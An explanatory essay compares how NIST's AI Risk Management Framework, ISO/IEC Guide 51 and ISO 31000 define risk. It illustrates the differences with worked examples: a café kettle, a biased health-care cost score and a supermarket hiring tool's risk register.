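# Three Conceptions of AI Risk: Harm to People, Engineering Hazards and Enterprise Objectives

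## Three definitions of risk

AI risk assessment means working out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system might do to people or organisations, how likely that is, and whether the risk is acceptable. The people who do this work come from different professions and do not all mean the same thing by "risk". A policy analyst assessing a hiring tool will usually think of the applicants it wrongly rejects. A safety engineer looks for ways a product can hurt someone and tries to estimate how often that will happen. A company's risk manager looks for anything that could keep the company from its goals, including a lawsuit by the rejected applicants or a rival's better tool.

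Each of the three conceptions has a published definition of risk. The harm-centred view starts from negative impacts on people, groups, organisations, society and the environment, and a framework from the US standards agency NIST gives its definition. ISO/IEC Guide 51 gives the definition for safety engineering, which finds and controls the hazards of a product or system. The international guideline ISO 31000 gives the definition for enterprise risk management, which deals with whatever may affect an organisation's objectives.

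The American text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is the only one specifically about AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, wrote it because Congress ordered it to in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The AI RMF is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. Its practical part sorts the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is preparing a new version. According to a notice on the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which appear in the definition of risk.

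### Probability and consequences in the AI RMF

NIST calls risk a "composite measure" of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. An event can be anything that happens with or because of the system. For example, a chatbot might give someone the wrong dose of a medicine, or a camera might match a face to the wrong name. The consequences may be positive, negative or both, so the general definition covers opportunities as well as threats.

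For negative outcomes alone, NIST defines risk more narrowly, as a function of the "negative impact, or magnitude of harm" that would follow if the event occurred and the "likelihood of occurrence". Probability and likelihood both mean chance here. The terms "composite" and "function" don't specify how to combine chance and magnitude, so one organisation may multiply two numbers while another places ratings such as "likely" and "serious" on a grid. The harm can affect anything from a single individual to the planet.

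### Harm and hazard in ISO/IEC Guide 51

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), for the committees that draft safety standards, so its vocabulary appears in standards for many kinds of product. The guide defines risk as a "combination" of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

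An electric kettle on a café counter illustrates the other basic terms. The boiling water is a hazard, a potential source of harm, even when the room is empty. When a customer's small child can reach the cord, there is a hazardous situation, because a person is now exposed to the hazard. The hazardous event occurs when the child pulls the cord and the kettle tips over, and the resulting scald is the harm.

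For ISO/IEC, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a child stands within reach of the cord on one day in 25, pulls it on one in 1,000 of those days, and half the time an adult catches the kettle. The probability of a scald on any one day is then 0.04 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 50,000, which comes to about 0.006 over 300 working days. Moving the kettle changes the exposure and a heavier base makes tipping rarer, but neither reduces the severity of a scald, because the water is just as hot.

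Failure is different from harm. A component or system fails when it cannot perform its required function within specified limits. If a kettle's thermostat breaks and the kettle no longer boils, the kettle has failed but nobody is hurt. The kettle that the child pulled over caused harm while working perfectly. AI systems can also do harm without failing. A model that ranks job applicants exactly as its developer specified may still treat some of them unfairly if the specification was poor.

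Suppose the café now buys a kettle with a short cord and a locking lid and puts it behind the counter. The remaining chance of a scald is the residual risk. ISO/IEC hold that every product contains hazards and so carries some risk, so they define safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", not freedom from all risk. They also advise drafters against using "safe" as a label because buyers may take the word for a guarantee, and they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

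### Uncertainty and objectives in ISO 31000

ISO 31000, a guideline for managing any kind of risk that an organisation faces, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces the 2018 wording in its glossary entry *Risk*, along with three explanatory notes. According to these notes, an effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be positive, negative or both. Objectives can be of different kinds and sit at different levels, such as a whole company or a single project. People usually express risk in terms of its sources, potential events, their consequences and their likelihood.

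Those five words don't mention harm or probability, and probability comes in only through the note on likelihood. If the café wants to serve every customer within five minutes, the dead thermostat matters a good deal because it makes the queue grow, even though it has injured no one. A new model that might boil water in half the time is also a source of risk in this sense, even though that effect would be welcome.

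In enterprise risk management, the child's scald counts directly if the café owner has made customers' safety an objective, and otherwise through the compensation claim and lost business. Enterprise vocabularies do cover injuries, but they treat them as effects on the organisation. *Key ERM Terms* (2025), the University of Tennessee's glossary of enterprise risk management, lists health, safety and environmental categories of impact alongside financial and reputational ones, but it defines impact as how far an event might affect the organisation, positively or negatively.

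Not everyone accepts that a possible gain is a risk. The British product-safety regulator OPSS uses "risk" only for events that can do harm and calls a possible benefit an "opportunity". Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that many experts reject including possible gains in the definition. According to ISO's *Risk management* page, the third edition of its risk management standard is at the committee draft stage, and the 2018 edition is still in force.

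### Kaplan and Garrick's triplet

A notation older than all three definitions makes them easier to compare. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer becomes one entry in a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

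R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability, xᵢ a measure of the damage it does, and N the number of scenarios on the list. Without the probabilities, the pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ) describe only the hazard. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, because the ship is a safeguard. Adding safeguards can make a risk arbitrarily small, but not zero.

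For the café, a year's injuries might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Damage | Probability of damage at least this bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam catches a server's hand | 0.300 | Red skin, no treatment | 0.326 |
| Water spills during pouring | 0.020 | Burn that needs treatment | 0.026 |
| Child pulls the kettle over | 0.006 | Scald, hospital stay | 0.006 |

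The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom, so the scenarios must not overlap. Plotted against damage, these sums form a staircase, which with enough scenarios approaches a smooth line that Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it reduces the curve to a single number, the average loss. A 1-in-10 chance of losing £10 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing £100,000 both average £1, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. They preferred to say that risk is probability "and" consequence, which is also the safest way to read "composite" in the AI RMF and "combination" in Guide 51.

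When both lives and property are at stake, x becomes a list of quantities and the curve becomes a surface. One of their examples is a 1,000-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel, with the number of people exposed on one axis and the radiation dose on the other. The chance that at least one person would receive even the smallest dose listed was about 1 in 85,000, and the chance that 1,000 or more people would receive the largest was about 1 in 234 million. The risk from an AI system that can cause both financial loss and unfair treatment should be laid out the same way, although there is no agreed unit for unfairness.

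Critics of an American study of reactor safety complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete, and that the dangerous scenario is the one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added one more entry, number N + 1, to cover everything not on the list. Analysts must then argue about what probability to give it, using whatever evidence they have, including the fact that nothing of that sort has happened yet. For a new technology, this entry may account for much of the risk, and there is little evidence about it.

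In Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, probability is a degree of belief. They used "frequency" for the results of repeated trials, and held that analysts need probability even more when they lack data. Aven (2010) was less satisfied with this approach and defined risk through events, consequences and uncertainties. In his scheme, probabilities help to describe a risk, and the analyst must state the background knowledge behind them. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still cites the triplet for computing probabilities and consequences, but notes that some people use "risk" to mean only the probability that a system fails within a given time.

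In this notation, much of the difference between the three definitions is in x. For Guide 51, x is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. The AI RMF includes many more kinds of harm, as well as benefits. For ISO 31000, x is the distance from an objective, in either direction. This fits the notation less well, because Kaplan and Garrick required a possible loss. Their example is an heir who does not yet know whether a rich relative has left $1 million or $2 million. They wrote that the heir is uncertain but hardly faces a risk, whereas under ISO 31000 an heir with plans for the money does face one.

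### Shared ground and borrowed wording

Guide 51 defines risk in terms of harm, as NIST's narrower formula does, so safety engineering is not concerned only with broken parts. It differs from the harm-centred view in which harms it covers and in how an assessor arrives at them.

Guide 51 covers only harm to health, property and the environment, and a standard written under it may cover less. ISO 12100, the machinery safety standard, excludes damage to property, domestic animals and the environment (ISO, 2010). NIST's AI RMF includes threats to civil liberties and rights, and harm to groups and communities. If a bank's model rejects a sound borrower because of the borrower's neighbourhood, nobody is injured and no property is damaged. The rejection is clearly a harm under the AI RMF but is hard to fit into Guide 51.

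Guide 51 and the AI RMF also differ in where an assessment can start. Under Guide 51, an assessor identifies a particular product's likely users, intended use and foreseeable misuse, then looks for each hazard from installation to disposal, and only then estimates the risk. The search for hazards and the ways they lead to harm is called hazard analysis. An assessor who follows the AI RMF can begin with the people a system may affect in a given setting, without having a faulty component or a physical hazard in mind.

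Researchers working on the most capable general-purpose AI have tended to favour Guide 51. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content, because they put human life and physical integrity first. Touzet and colleagues reason that ISO 31000 is about the organisation, whereas the risks of advanced AI fall on society. This is a good argument against measuring risk by a developer's objectives, but a weaker one for Guide 51, whose definition of harm does not mention society. Ziosi and colleagues say the guide covers harm to "people, society and infrastructure", which is broader than its text.

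The third definition, from the AI RMF, is less independent than it looks. NIST credits ISO 31000 for the statement that impacts can be positive, negative or both and can result in opportunities or threats. It also quotes ISO 31000's definition of risk management, which is about directing and controlling "an organization". The formula for negative impacts comes from Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource*, the White House Office of Management and Budget's 2016 policy on federal agencies' information systems.

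In the circular, risk measures "the extent to which an entity is threatened", as a function of "adverse impact, or magnitude of harm" and likelihood. NIST kept the function almost word for word but replaced the threatened entity with the long list of those who can suffer harm. This widening was not wholly new, since OMB had already defined risk management to include risks to individuals, other organisations and the nation. NIST left out the central word of ISO 31000's definition, "objectives", but used it in describing risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk "in order to achieve its objectives". The AI RMF is therefore a hybrid that includes harm to outsiders but largely lets the organisation decide, within the law and the norms of its sector, how much of that harm to risk.

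ISO and IEC, by contrast, deliberately kept their two traditions separate. ISO/IEC's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002) set out general risk management terms and referred readers to Guide 51 for safety questions.

The definitions also lead to different documents. An enterprise programme typically produces a risk register, a running list of risks. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guideline for NIST, technology risk registers feed into an enterprise risk profile so that senior leaders see those risks alongside all the others. A safety assessment produces a record of hazards, risk estimates and protective measures. The harm-centred view typically leads to an impact assessment, a study of how a system may affect individuals, groups and society.

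| | Harm-centred view (AI RMF) | Safety engineering (Guide 51) | Enterprise risk management (ISO 31000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Possible impacts of an AI system in its setting | Hazards of a product or system in use and foreseeable misuse | The organisation's objectives |
| Whose loss counts | Individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment | People, property and the environment | The organisation's; other people's losses where they bear on its objectives |
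| Role of probability | Half of the measure, often hard to quantify | Probability of the harm itself, including exposure and the chance to avoid it | Not in the definition; likelihood is one of the usual terms of description |
| Who sets the acceptable level | The organisation, within law and sector norms | Standards committees and manufacturers, by "the current values of society" | The organisation |
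| Typical output | Impact assessment | Record of hazards, risk estimates, protective measures and residual risk | Risk register and enterprise risk profile |

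## Harm to people, groups and society in the NIST framework

NIST's formula for negative risk combines the likelihood and magnitude of harm but does not define harm. The AI RMF explains the term mostly through examples. A chart in its opening chapter groups possible harms into harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, and divides harm to people into three levels.

| Who or what suffers | NIST's examples | An illustration |
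|---|---|---|
| A person | Loss of rights, civil liberties, physical or psychological safety, or economic opportunity | A tenant-screening model confuses two people with the same name, and one of them loses a flat |
| A group or community | Discrimination against part of the population | A call centre's speech recogniser misunderstands speakers of one dialect more often than other callers |
| Society | Damage to democratic participation or access to education | Cloned voices phone thousands of voters with the wrong polling date |
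| An organisation | Disrupted operations, security breaches, lost money, a damaged reputation | An attacker gets customer records out of an insurer's chatbot |
| An ecosystem | Damage to finance, supply chains and other interdependent systems, or to natural resources and the planet | Many funds' trading models sell the same bonds in the same minute |

"Ecosystem" here means any set of things that depend on one another, so it covers the global financial system as well as a river. One event can also belong in several rows. The chatbot leak costs the insurer money and exposes the customers, so an assessor who fills in only the insurer's row misses most of the people involved.

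### From context to impacts

"Map", one of the four headings in the AI RMF, covers the search for harms. It starts with the setting in which people will use a system and turns to particular impacts later. A letting agency that wants to buy the tenant-screening model, for example, would first write down what the model is for, who will operate it, which housing and credit laws apply, and what the developer assumed about the data. It should also ask how its staff will treat the score, because according to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), people often assume AI systems are more objective than humans, whether or not they are.

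The agency next identifies the people the software affects, including the staff who use it and the applicants, who do not use it but have the most to lose. NIST warns that a system may harm communities that do not use it directly, and that a deployer may not realise that its own use carries risks the developer did not foresee. The agency then describes each benefit, such as faster decisions, and each harm, such as wrongful rejections. It estimates their likelihood and size from past uses of similar models, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. The agency itself decides how many wrongful rejections are too many.

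### Security, privacy and the drafts of 2021–2022

This way of working grew out of NIST's guidance on computer security. An early edition of SP 800-30, NIST's guide to risk assessment, focused on protecting an organisation's information and, through it, the organisation's mission. In a later edition, NIST added impacts on individuals, other organisations and the nation. All these impacts still had to begin with a security failure, because NIST defines an impact in its security vocabulary as the effect of losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system.

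NIST's *Privacy Engineering and Risk Management* (NISTIR 8062), published in January 2017, dropped that condition. Its main example is the smart electricity meter, which can reveal when a family is at home and which appliances it uses. Some communities objected mainly to what the utility would learn, and less to the risk that hackers might steal the data. NIST called this a "byproduct" risk, meaning that the processing is planned and authorised but still causes problems for people. The report's glossary takes its definition of risk from SP 800-30, but changes the threatened party from "an entity" to "an entity or individual".

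The new approach raised the question of whose losses to count. In the draft report, *Privacy Risk Management for Federal Information Systems*, Garcia, Lefkovitz and Lightman (2015) found the impact on individuals hard to assess and also considered the impact on the organisation, asking reviewers whether this was appropriate. In RILA's *Comments on Privacy Risk Management for Federal Information*, a group of trade associations expressed "strong concerns" about the draft's direction. In the final report, NIST acknowledged that individuals, not agencies, directly experience privacy problems, but let agencies use the effects on themselves as a stand-in for the impact on individuals. These effects include legal costs, lost trust, low staff morale and people's reluctance to use a service.

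NIST began work on the AI framework with a request for information in July 2021 and a workshop that October, and used the results in its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021). The first full draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), came out in March. NIST announced it as a way to manage "enterprise and societal risks", so the framework addressed risks to both organisations and the public from the start. A second draft followed in August.

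NIST's definition of risk changed as the framework was drafted. *NIST will cultivate trust in AI by developing a framework* (2022), a commentary that appeared shortly before the second draft, quotes NIST as defining risk by how far an entity is "negatively influenced by a potential circumstance or event". This is close to the security definition, but with the milder "negatively influenced" in place of "threatened". Yet in the first draft NIST also allowed that some risks can be positive. The technology trade association ITI noted in its comments that this matched ISO's vocabulary, and asked NIST to align the framework with other international standards, including the one on AI risk management that became ISO/IEC 23894. The final text of January 2023 follows ISO 31000 on this point, which is the direction ITI wanted, though other commenters may have asked for the same thing.

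### Harm without failure

The privacy work is useful mainly because it lets an assessor record a harm when nothing has failed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents a case from American health care, in which a large teaching hospital used a commercial score to choose patients for extra care. The score used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's treatment would cost the following year. Patients in the top 3% automatically became candidates for a programme with more nursing attention and easier appointments.

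The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Among patients with the same score, Black and White patients went on to have about the same medical costs, so the score worked as its developer had intended. But the Black patients were sicker. At the cut-off for the programme, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26% more than the White patients' 3.8.

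The gap came from using cost as a measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had more trouble getting care. A score trained on spending therefore rated them as healthier than they were. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, which raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

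The score had not failed in engineering terms, so a log of failures would have been empty. A safety engineer could fairly answer that the specification was at fault, since the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients and bought a forecast of spending. But someone has to notice the harm before anyone looks for such a fault, and here that required comparing the health of two groups of patients. The AI RMF gives an assessor reason to make this comparison, because it lists discrimination against a group as a harm and warns that harms may fall unevenly on sub-groups. It doesn't supply the health records or specify which groups to compare.

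The software was also only part of the cause. In a release on its study of AI bias, NIST (2022) traced bias to human and institutional factors as well as to data and algorithms. Unequal access to care is one of these human and institutional factors, and it predates the score.

The score's manufacturer repeated the single-hospital analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers to test a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the measured excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%. In 2024, Siddique and colleagues reviewed 63 studies of health-care algorithms and found that some algorithms widened racial disparities, some narrowed them, and others made no significant difference to the outcomes studied.

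It is less clear how much the excluded patients lost, because missing a place in a care programme harms a patient only if the programme helps. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) reported a randomised trial of a programme in Camden, New Jersey, for 800 people with very frequent hospital stays. Within six months, 62% of patients were back in hospital whether or not they had been offered the programme. Those patients were sicker and poorer than most, and the programme was of a different kind, so the trial does not show that the teaching hospital's programme was useless. But Obermeyer and colleagues measured who got places, and measuring the harm from not getting one would take a further study.

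An organisation that records only incidents can still miss harms like this. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses the US government's new abbreviation for AI, announces a report on attacks and on harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Nobody misused the hospital's score, it did not malfunction, and it would count as an unintended action only if the term were read broadly.

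### Should harm define AI safety?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a "Safety Conception" of the field, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They contrast this with an "Engineering Conception", which makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. They reason that the Engineering Conception must be about methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is, because if it were only about the aim of reducing harm, it would be the same as their own view.

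Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the two concepts of AI safety by whether they explain what existing work in the field has in common and whether they help to reduce harm. Arguments about whether intelligent agents would have reasons to act against people, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them, are familiar parts of AI safety, but engineering methods don't cover them. To test which concept better reduces harm, they imagine one research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they should prevent, and another that does the same but gives priority only to engineering. The second will sometimes pass over a project that should prevent more harm. Treating safety as engineering also lets developers say they are committed to safety while they ignore research on how a system affects society.

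This comparison assumes that the first community can tell which projects will prevent the most harm. Much of safety engineering's method exists to find that out. A community that admits any well-meant project may spend heavily on work that changes nothing, so a rule that excludes some good projects could still prevent more harm overall. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that their definition allows every engineering method but doesn't require engineering. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't show that the first community would do better in practice, because that depends on standards of evidence, which the definition doesn't provide.

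They do address the objection that work on catastrophes would lose its priority. They answer that it would remain a priority if it prevents more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it does not. That answer also requires being able to rank the projects.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument concerns a research field, and someone assessing a single product can aim to reduce harm and use engineering methods to do it. But the argument helps show the limits of a harm-centred assessment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave many questions about power and legitimacy, justice for people already harmed, and openness valued for its own sake outside AI safety. A patient who cannot find out why a score excluded them may have a legitimate complaint even if the score was right. The AI RMF lists transparency among the qualities of a trustworthy system, but an assessor who records only harms could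 miss this complaint.

### Units, causes and disputed harms

NIST's chart gives no common unit for comparing the harms in its different rows. Suppose a new version of the tenant-screening model would cut wrongful rejections from 50 a year to 30 but would require all 2,000 applicants to hand over their bank statements. An assessor could count both effects and still not know which version is less harmful. NIST accepts that assessors can measure the size of such a trade-off but cannot settle it by analysis, because the answer depends on the values at stake.

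The privacy report allows an organisation to use its own costs as a stand-in for harm to people, which would produce a single figure in dollars. That figure would undercount harm to people who cannot sue, complain or take their business elsewhere, because they cost the organisation little. The patients passed over because of the hospital's score did not know this had happened, so they caused almost none of these costs.

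Nor does the harm-centred view include a model of causes. Slides by NIST (2015) set two equations side by side:

security risk = vulnerability × threat × impact

privacy risk = likelihood of a problematic data action × impact

The security equation has separate terms for a threat, the weakness it exploits and the damage that results. The privacy equation replaces the first two with a single likelihood that some handling of data will cause a problem for a representative set of people. NIST reported that pilot projects using this model identified and ranked new privacy risks, and that the results exceeded its expectations. That is encouraging, but NIST also developed the model. The AI RMF's formula for harm has the same structure. The hospital could have used it to record that Black patients were missing out, but to correct the score it also had to learn that predicting cost was the reason.

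Averages can also hide harm. The privacy report estimates likelihood for a "representative or typical individual", but a system that works well for the typical person may work badly for a minority. Other harms are spread so thinly that no individual can show a loss. Suppose a news feed gives politics less space and turnout among its million users drops from 60% to 59.9%. A thousand fewer people have voted, but no one can identify them, and turnout ordinarily varies between elections by far more than a tenth of a point. Only an experiment that gave similar users different feeds could connect the drop to the feed, and it would need millions of users to detect so small a change. The AI RMF lets an assessor list "harm to democratic participation" without any such test.

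People also disagree about what counts as harm. NIST chose the term "privacy problem" over "privacy harm" so that engineers and privacy specialists could discuss it more dispassionately, but the hospital's score shows why changing the term cannot end the disagreement. An insurer might call the score fair because patients with equal scores cost the same whatever their race. Obermeyer and colleagues called it biased because those patients were not equally sick. Both observations are accurate, and choosing between them means deciding what the programme was for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that people working on AI safety take for granted that an outcome is harmful and can be measured. Arguments about either assumption often fall outside the field as they define it.

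### The revision of the AI RMF

Since July 2025 that disagreement has affected the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan includes an instruction to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and describes this as part of protecting free speech and keeping social agendas out of AI. On that view, the 2023 text had presented political judgements as technical guidance.

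A literal reading of the instruction would leave the chart of harms unchanged, because none of the three terms appears in it. It would change other parts of the framework, such as a category under "govern" that gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. A broader reading could change much more, because NIST's summary of the framework warns of "inequitable" outcomes for individuals and communities and defines sustainability, and the chart itself mentions discrimination, democratic participation and the planet. NIST has not said publicly which reading it will follow.

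The revision was still unpublished in early December 2026. The framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, says only that version 1.0 "is being revised" and still offers the 2023 text. In April 2026 NIST proposed a companion guide for critical infrastructure that builds on that text. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the guide as a set of specific practices for operators in sectors such as energy, water and transport.

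A second instruction about wording came in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies still used the old term. By the end of that month NIST had renamed its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its original name. Renaming the technology does not change the framework's list of harms, whereas deleting an example of harm could change what an assessor looks for.

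Any such deletion would leave NIST's formula unchanged, since it refers to "harm" without defining it. This makes the framework adaptable, but it also means that a government can change what the framework covers in practice without changing the definition of risk. The effect is limited because the AI RMF is voluntary and its chart gives only examples, so a false polling date that keeps people from voting is still a harm even if the document doesn't mention misinformation. But an assessor who is short of time will probably work from the chart's examples, and a harm missing from them is easier to overlook.

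Guide 51 also relies on a list of harms, but its list is part of the definition, and changing it requires agreement among national standards bodies. This makes the list harder for one government to shorten, and just as hard for anyone to extend to unfair treatment. A test could replace the list. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm, in the sense relevant to criminal law, as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. Under that test, a wrongly rejected tenant has suffered harm even if a document's examples don't include such a case, although people would still disagree about which setbacks are wrongful.

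## Risk to an organisation's objectives

Under Feinberg's test, a wrongful rejection harms the person rejected, however it affects the organisation responsible, but in enterprise risk management it counts only as far as it affects the organisation's objectives. Under ISO 31000, managers describe the organisation's situation and set risk criteria, then identify, analyse and evaluate the risks, treat those that exceed the criteria, and record and report the results. They are supposed to consult the people concerned throughout and revisit the work as things change.

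### A hiring tool in the ISO 31000 process

A supermarket chain might buy an AI tool that scores every job applicant and rejects the low scorers before a recruiter sees their applications.

The chain's managers begin with the context. They want to fill each vacancy within three weeks, spend a fifth less on recruitment and stay within employment law. Under the risk criteria they set, any risk with an expected cost of $500,000 or more a year goes to the board, and department heads deal with the rest. Much of the outcome depends on these choices, which the managers make before anyone has looked at the tool.

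To identify risks, the managers look for anything that could help or hinder those objectives. The tool might fill vacancies faster than planned, or its supplier might go out of business. The tool might also turn away people who could do the job well. A manager thinking of the three objectives will probably record this as "rejected applicants sue for discrimination", which treats the lawsuit as the event that counts and the rejection as only its cause.

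The analysis covers likelihood and consequences, how well existing controls work, and how confident the analysts are. The chain's lawyers put the chance of a claim at 5% a year and its cost at $4 million, an average of $200,000 a year. They should add that the 5% is a guess based on a handful of cases.

The managers then evaluate the risk by comparing it with the criteria. Under ISO 31000, they can take no further action, consider treatment, analyse the risk further, keep the existing controls or reconsider the objectives. Since $200,000 is well below the threshold, the head of personnel keeps the existing control, which is a yearly check by the supplier, and doesn't look into changing the tool or insuring against claims. The risk goes into the register next to one from the chain's automated ordering system.

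| Risk | Objective affected | Yearly chance | Cost if it happens | Expected yearly cost | Owner | Goes to the board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering system goes down | Keep shelves stocked | 20% | $5 million | $1 million | Head of IT | Yes |
| Rejected applicants sue | Stay within employment law | 5% | $4 million | $0.2 million | Head of personnel | No |

The board's report therefore covers the outage but not the hiring tool. A director could ask about the tool, but would need to know enough about AI to think of asking. Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, summarises a survey of 130 executives in which only 23% rated their boards as highly AI literate.

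### How the ranking changes when everyone's losses count

Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 2,000 capable applicants a year, and each loses $3,000 in wages before finding other work. Together they lose $6 million a year, which is 30 times the register's figure for the hiring tool and six times the expected cost of the outage.

The expected yearly cost of any risk to an organisation is

E = Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ

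where pⱼ is the probability of outcome j in a year and cⱼ is what that outcome costs the organisation. Other people's losses affect E only if they change some c. Splitting the cost into two parts makes this visible:

E = D + rH

D is the expected loss the organisation suffers directly, H is the expected loss to everyone else, and r is the fraction of H that the organisation bears through claims, fines or lost custom. A ranking by harm to everyone uses D + H instead of D + rH. Compensation doesn't add to that total, because it only moves money from the chain to the applicants.

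| Risk | D | H | r | Cost to the chain (D + rH) | Loss to everyone (D + H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | $1 million | 0, if customers simply shop elsewhere | n/a | $1 million | $1 million |
| Hiring tool | 0 | $6 million | 1/30 | $0.2 million | $6 million |

If the chance of a $4 million claim rose from 5% to more than 25%, the hiring tool would come first in the register too, even though nothing had changed for the applicants. The fraction r can also be greater than 1, because a scandal may cost a company more than its victims lost. Its managers then have reason to take the risk more seriously than the harm alone would justify.

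The outage is both more likely and more expensive than the claim, so the chain would rank it first even without multiplying chance by cost, the shortcut that Kaplan and Garrick objected to. It would also come first on a grid of ratings. The $6 million figure is less reliable. It counts only wages, and it would be the same if the 2,000 rejections were scattered at random instead of concentrated in one ethnic group.

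Objectives do not have to be financial either. If the chain had made fair hiring an objective, with a limit of 200 wrongful rejections a year, the tool would have exceeded the limit tenfold. But the managers would have had to find out how many capable people the tool was rejecting, which the lawyers' estimate did not require.

### Guidance for AI from ISO/IEC and NIST

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 23894 in February 2023 to apply this process to AI. It follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds guidance specific to AI. One annex lists possible objectives, including fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. Another lists sources of risk, such as a complex operating environment, a high level of automation or poor training data. A third maps risk management to the stages of an AI system's life cycle.

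The standard would have helped the supermarket's managers by advising them to consider what individuals and communities stand to lose, as well as what the business stands to lose, and to assess the impact on the business separately from the impacts on individuals and society. If they had followed this advice, the chain's records would include the applicants' $6 million. But ISO/IEC let each organisation decide how to weigh these impacts against one another, so the managers could record the $6 million and still apply their $500,000 threshold to the business impact alone.

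NIST's draft SP 800-221 Rev. 1, which Witte wrote, deals with a different problem: technical staff and executives describe risk in different terms. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists the fields it covers, including cybersecurity, privacy and "super intelligence", which presumably means AI, since NIST's topic page on AI now has that title. The draft is meant to help organisations express the risks in all these fields "in financial, mission, and reputational terms". For the supermarket, the result might look like this:

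| Technical finding | Financial | Mission | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordering system has no backup server | 20% chance of losing $5 million | Empty shelves for two days | Complaints and some local news coverage |
| The hiring tool treats career breaks as a lack of experience | 5% chance of a $4 million claim | None, since vacancies still fill on time | National coverage if someone sues |

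The translation is useful because few directors could judge what a missing server means for the business. But the applicants' lost wages don't fit in any of the three columns. A public agency might fill in the mission column differently. If an unemployment office exists to pay everyone who qualifies, a model that wrongly refuses 2,000 claims defeats the office's mission even if nobody sues.

Companion guidance from NIST explains how to combine risk data across an organisation so that senior leaders can track opportunities as well as threats. Managers may drop small entries, such as the $0.2 million claim, each time they combine registers. The SP 800-221 draft may still change, since NIST is taking comments until 7 December 2026.

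### What companies tell investors

Companies rarely publish their risk registers, so researchers study what companies tell investors. Companies listed in the United States file an annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form 10-K, and one section covers risk factors. A risk belongs there if it is "material", meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities.

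In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found that only two were not about AI.

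The researchers also classified 444 sentences from 50 companies, because a keyword count can't show what kind of risk a company means. The companies were the ten largest US technology companies, 20 drawn at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, such as the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act or the possibility of falling behind rivals.

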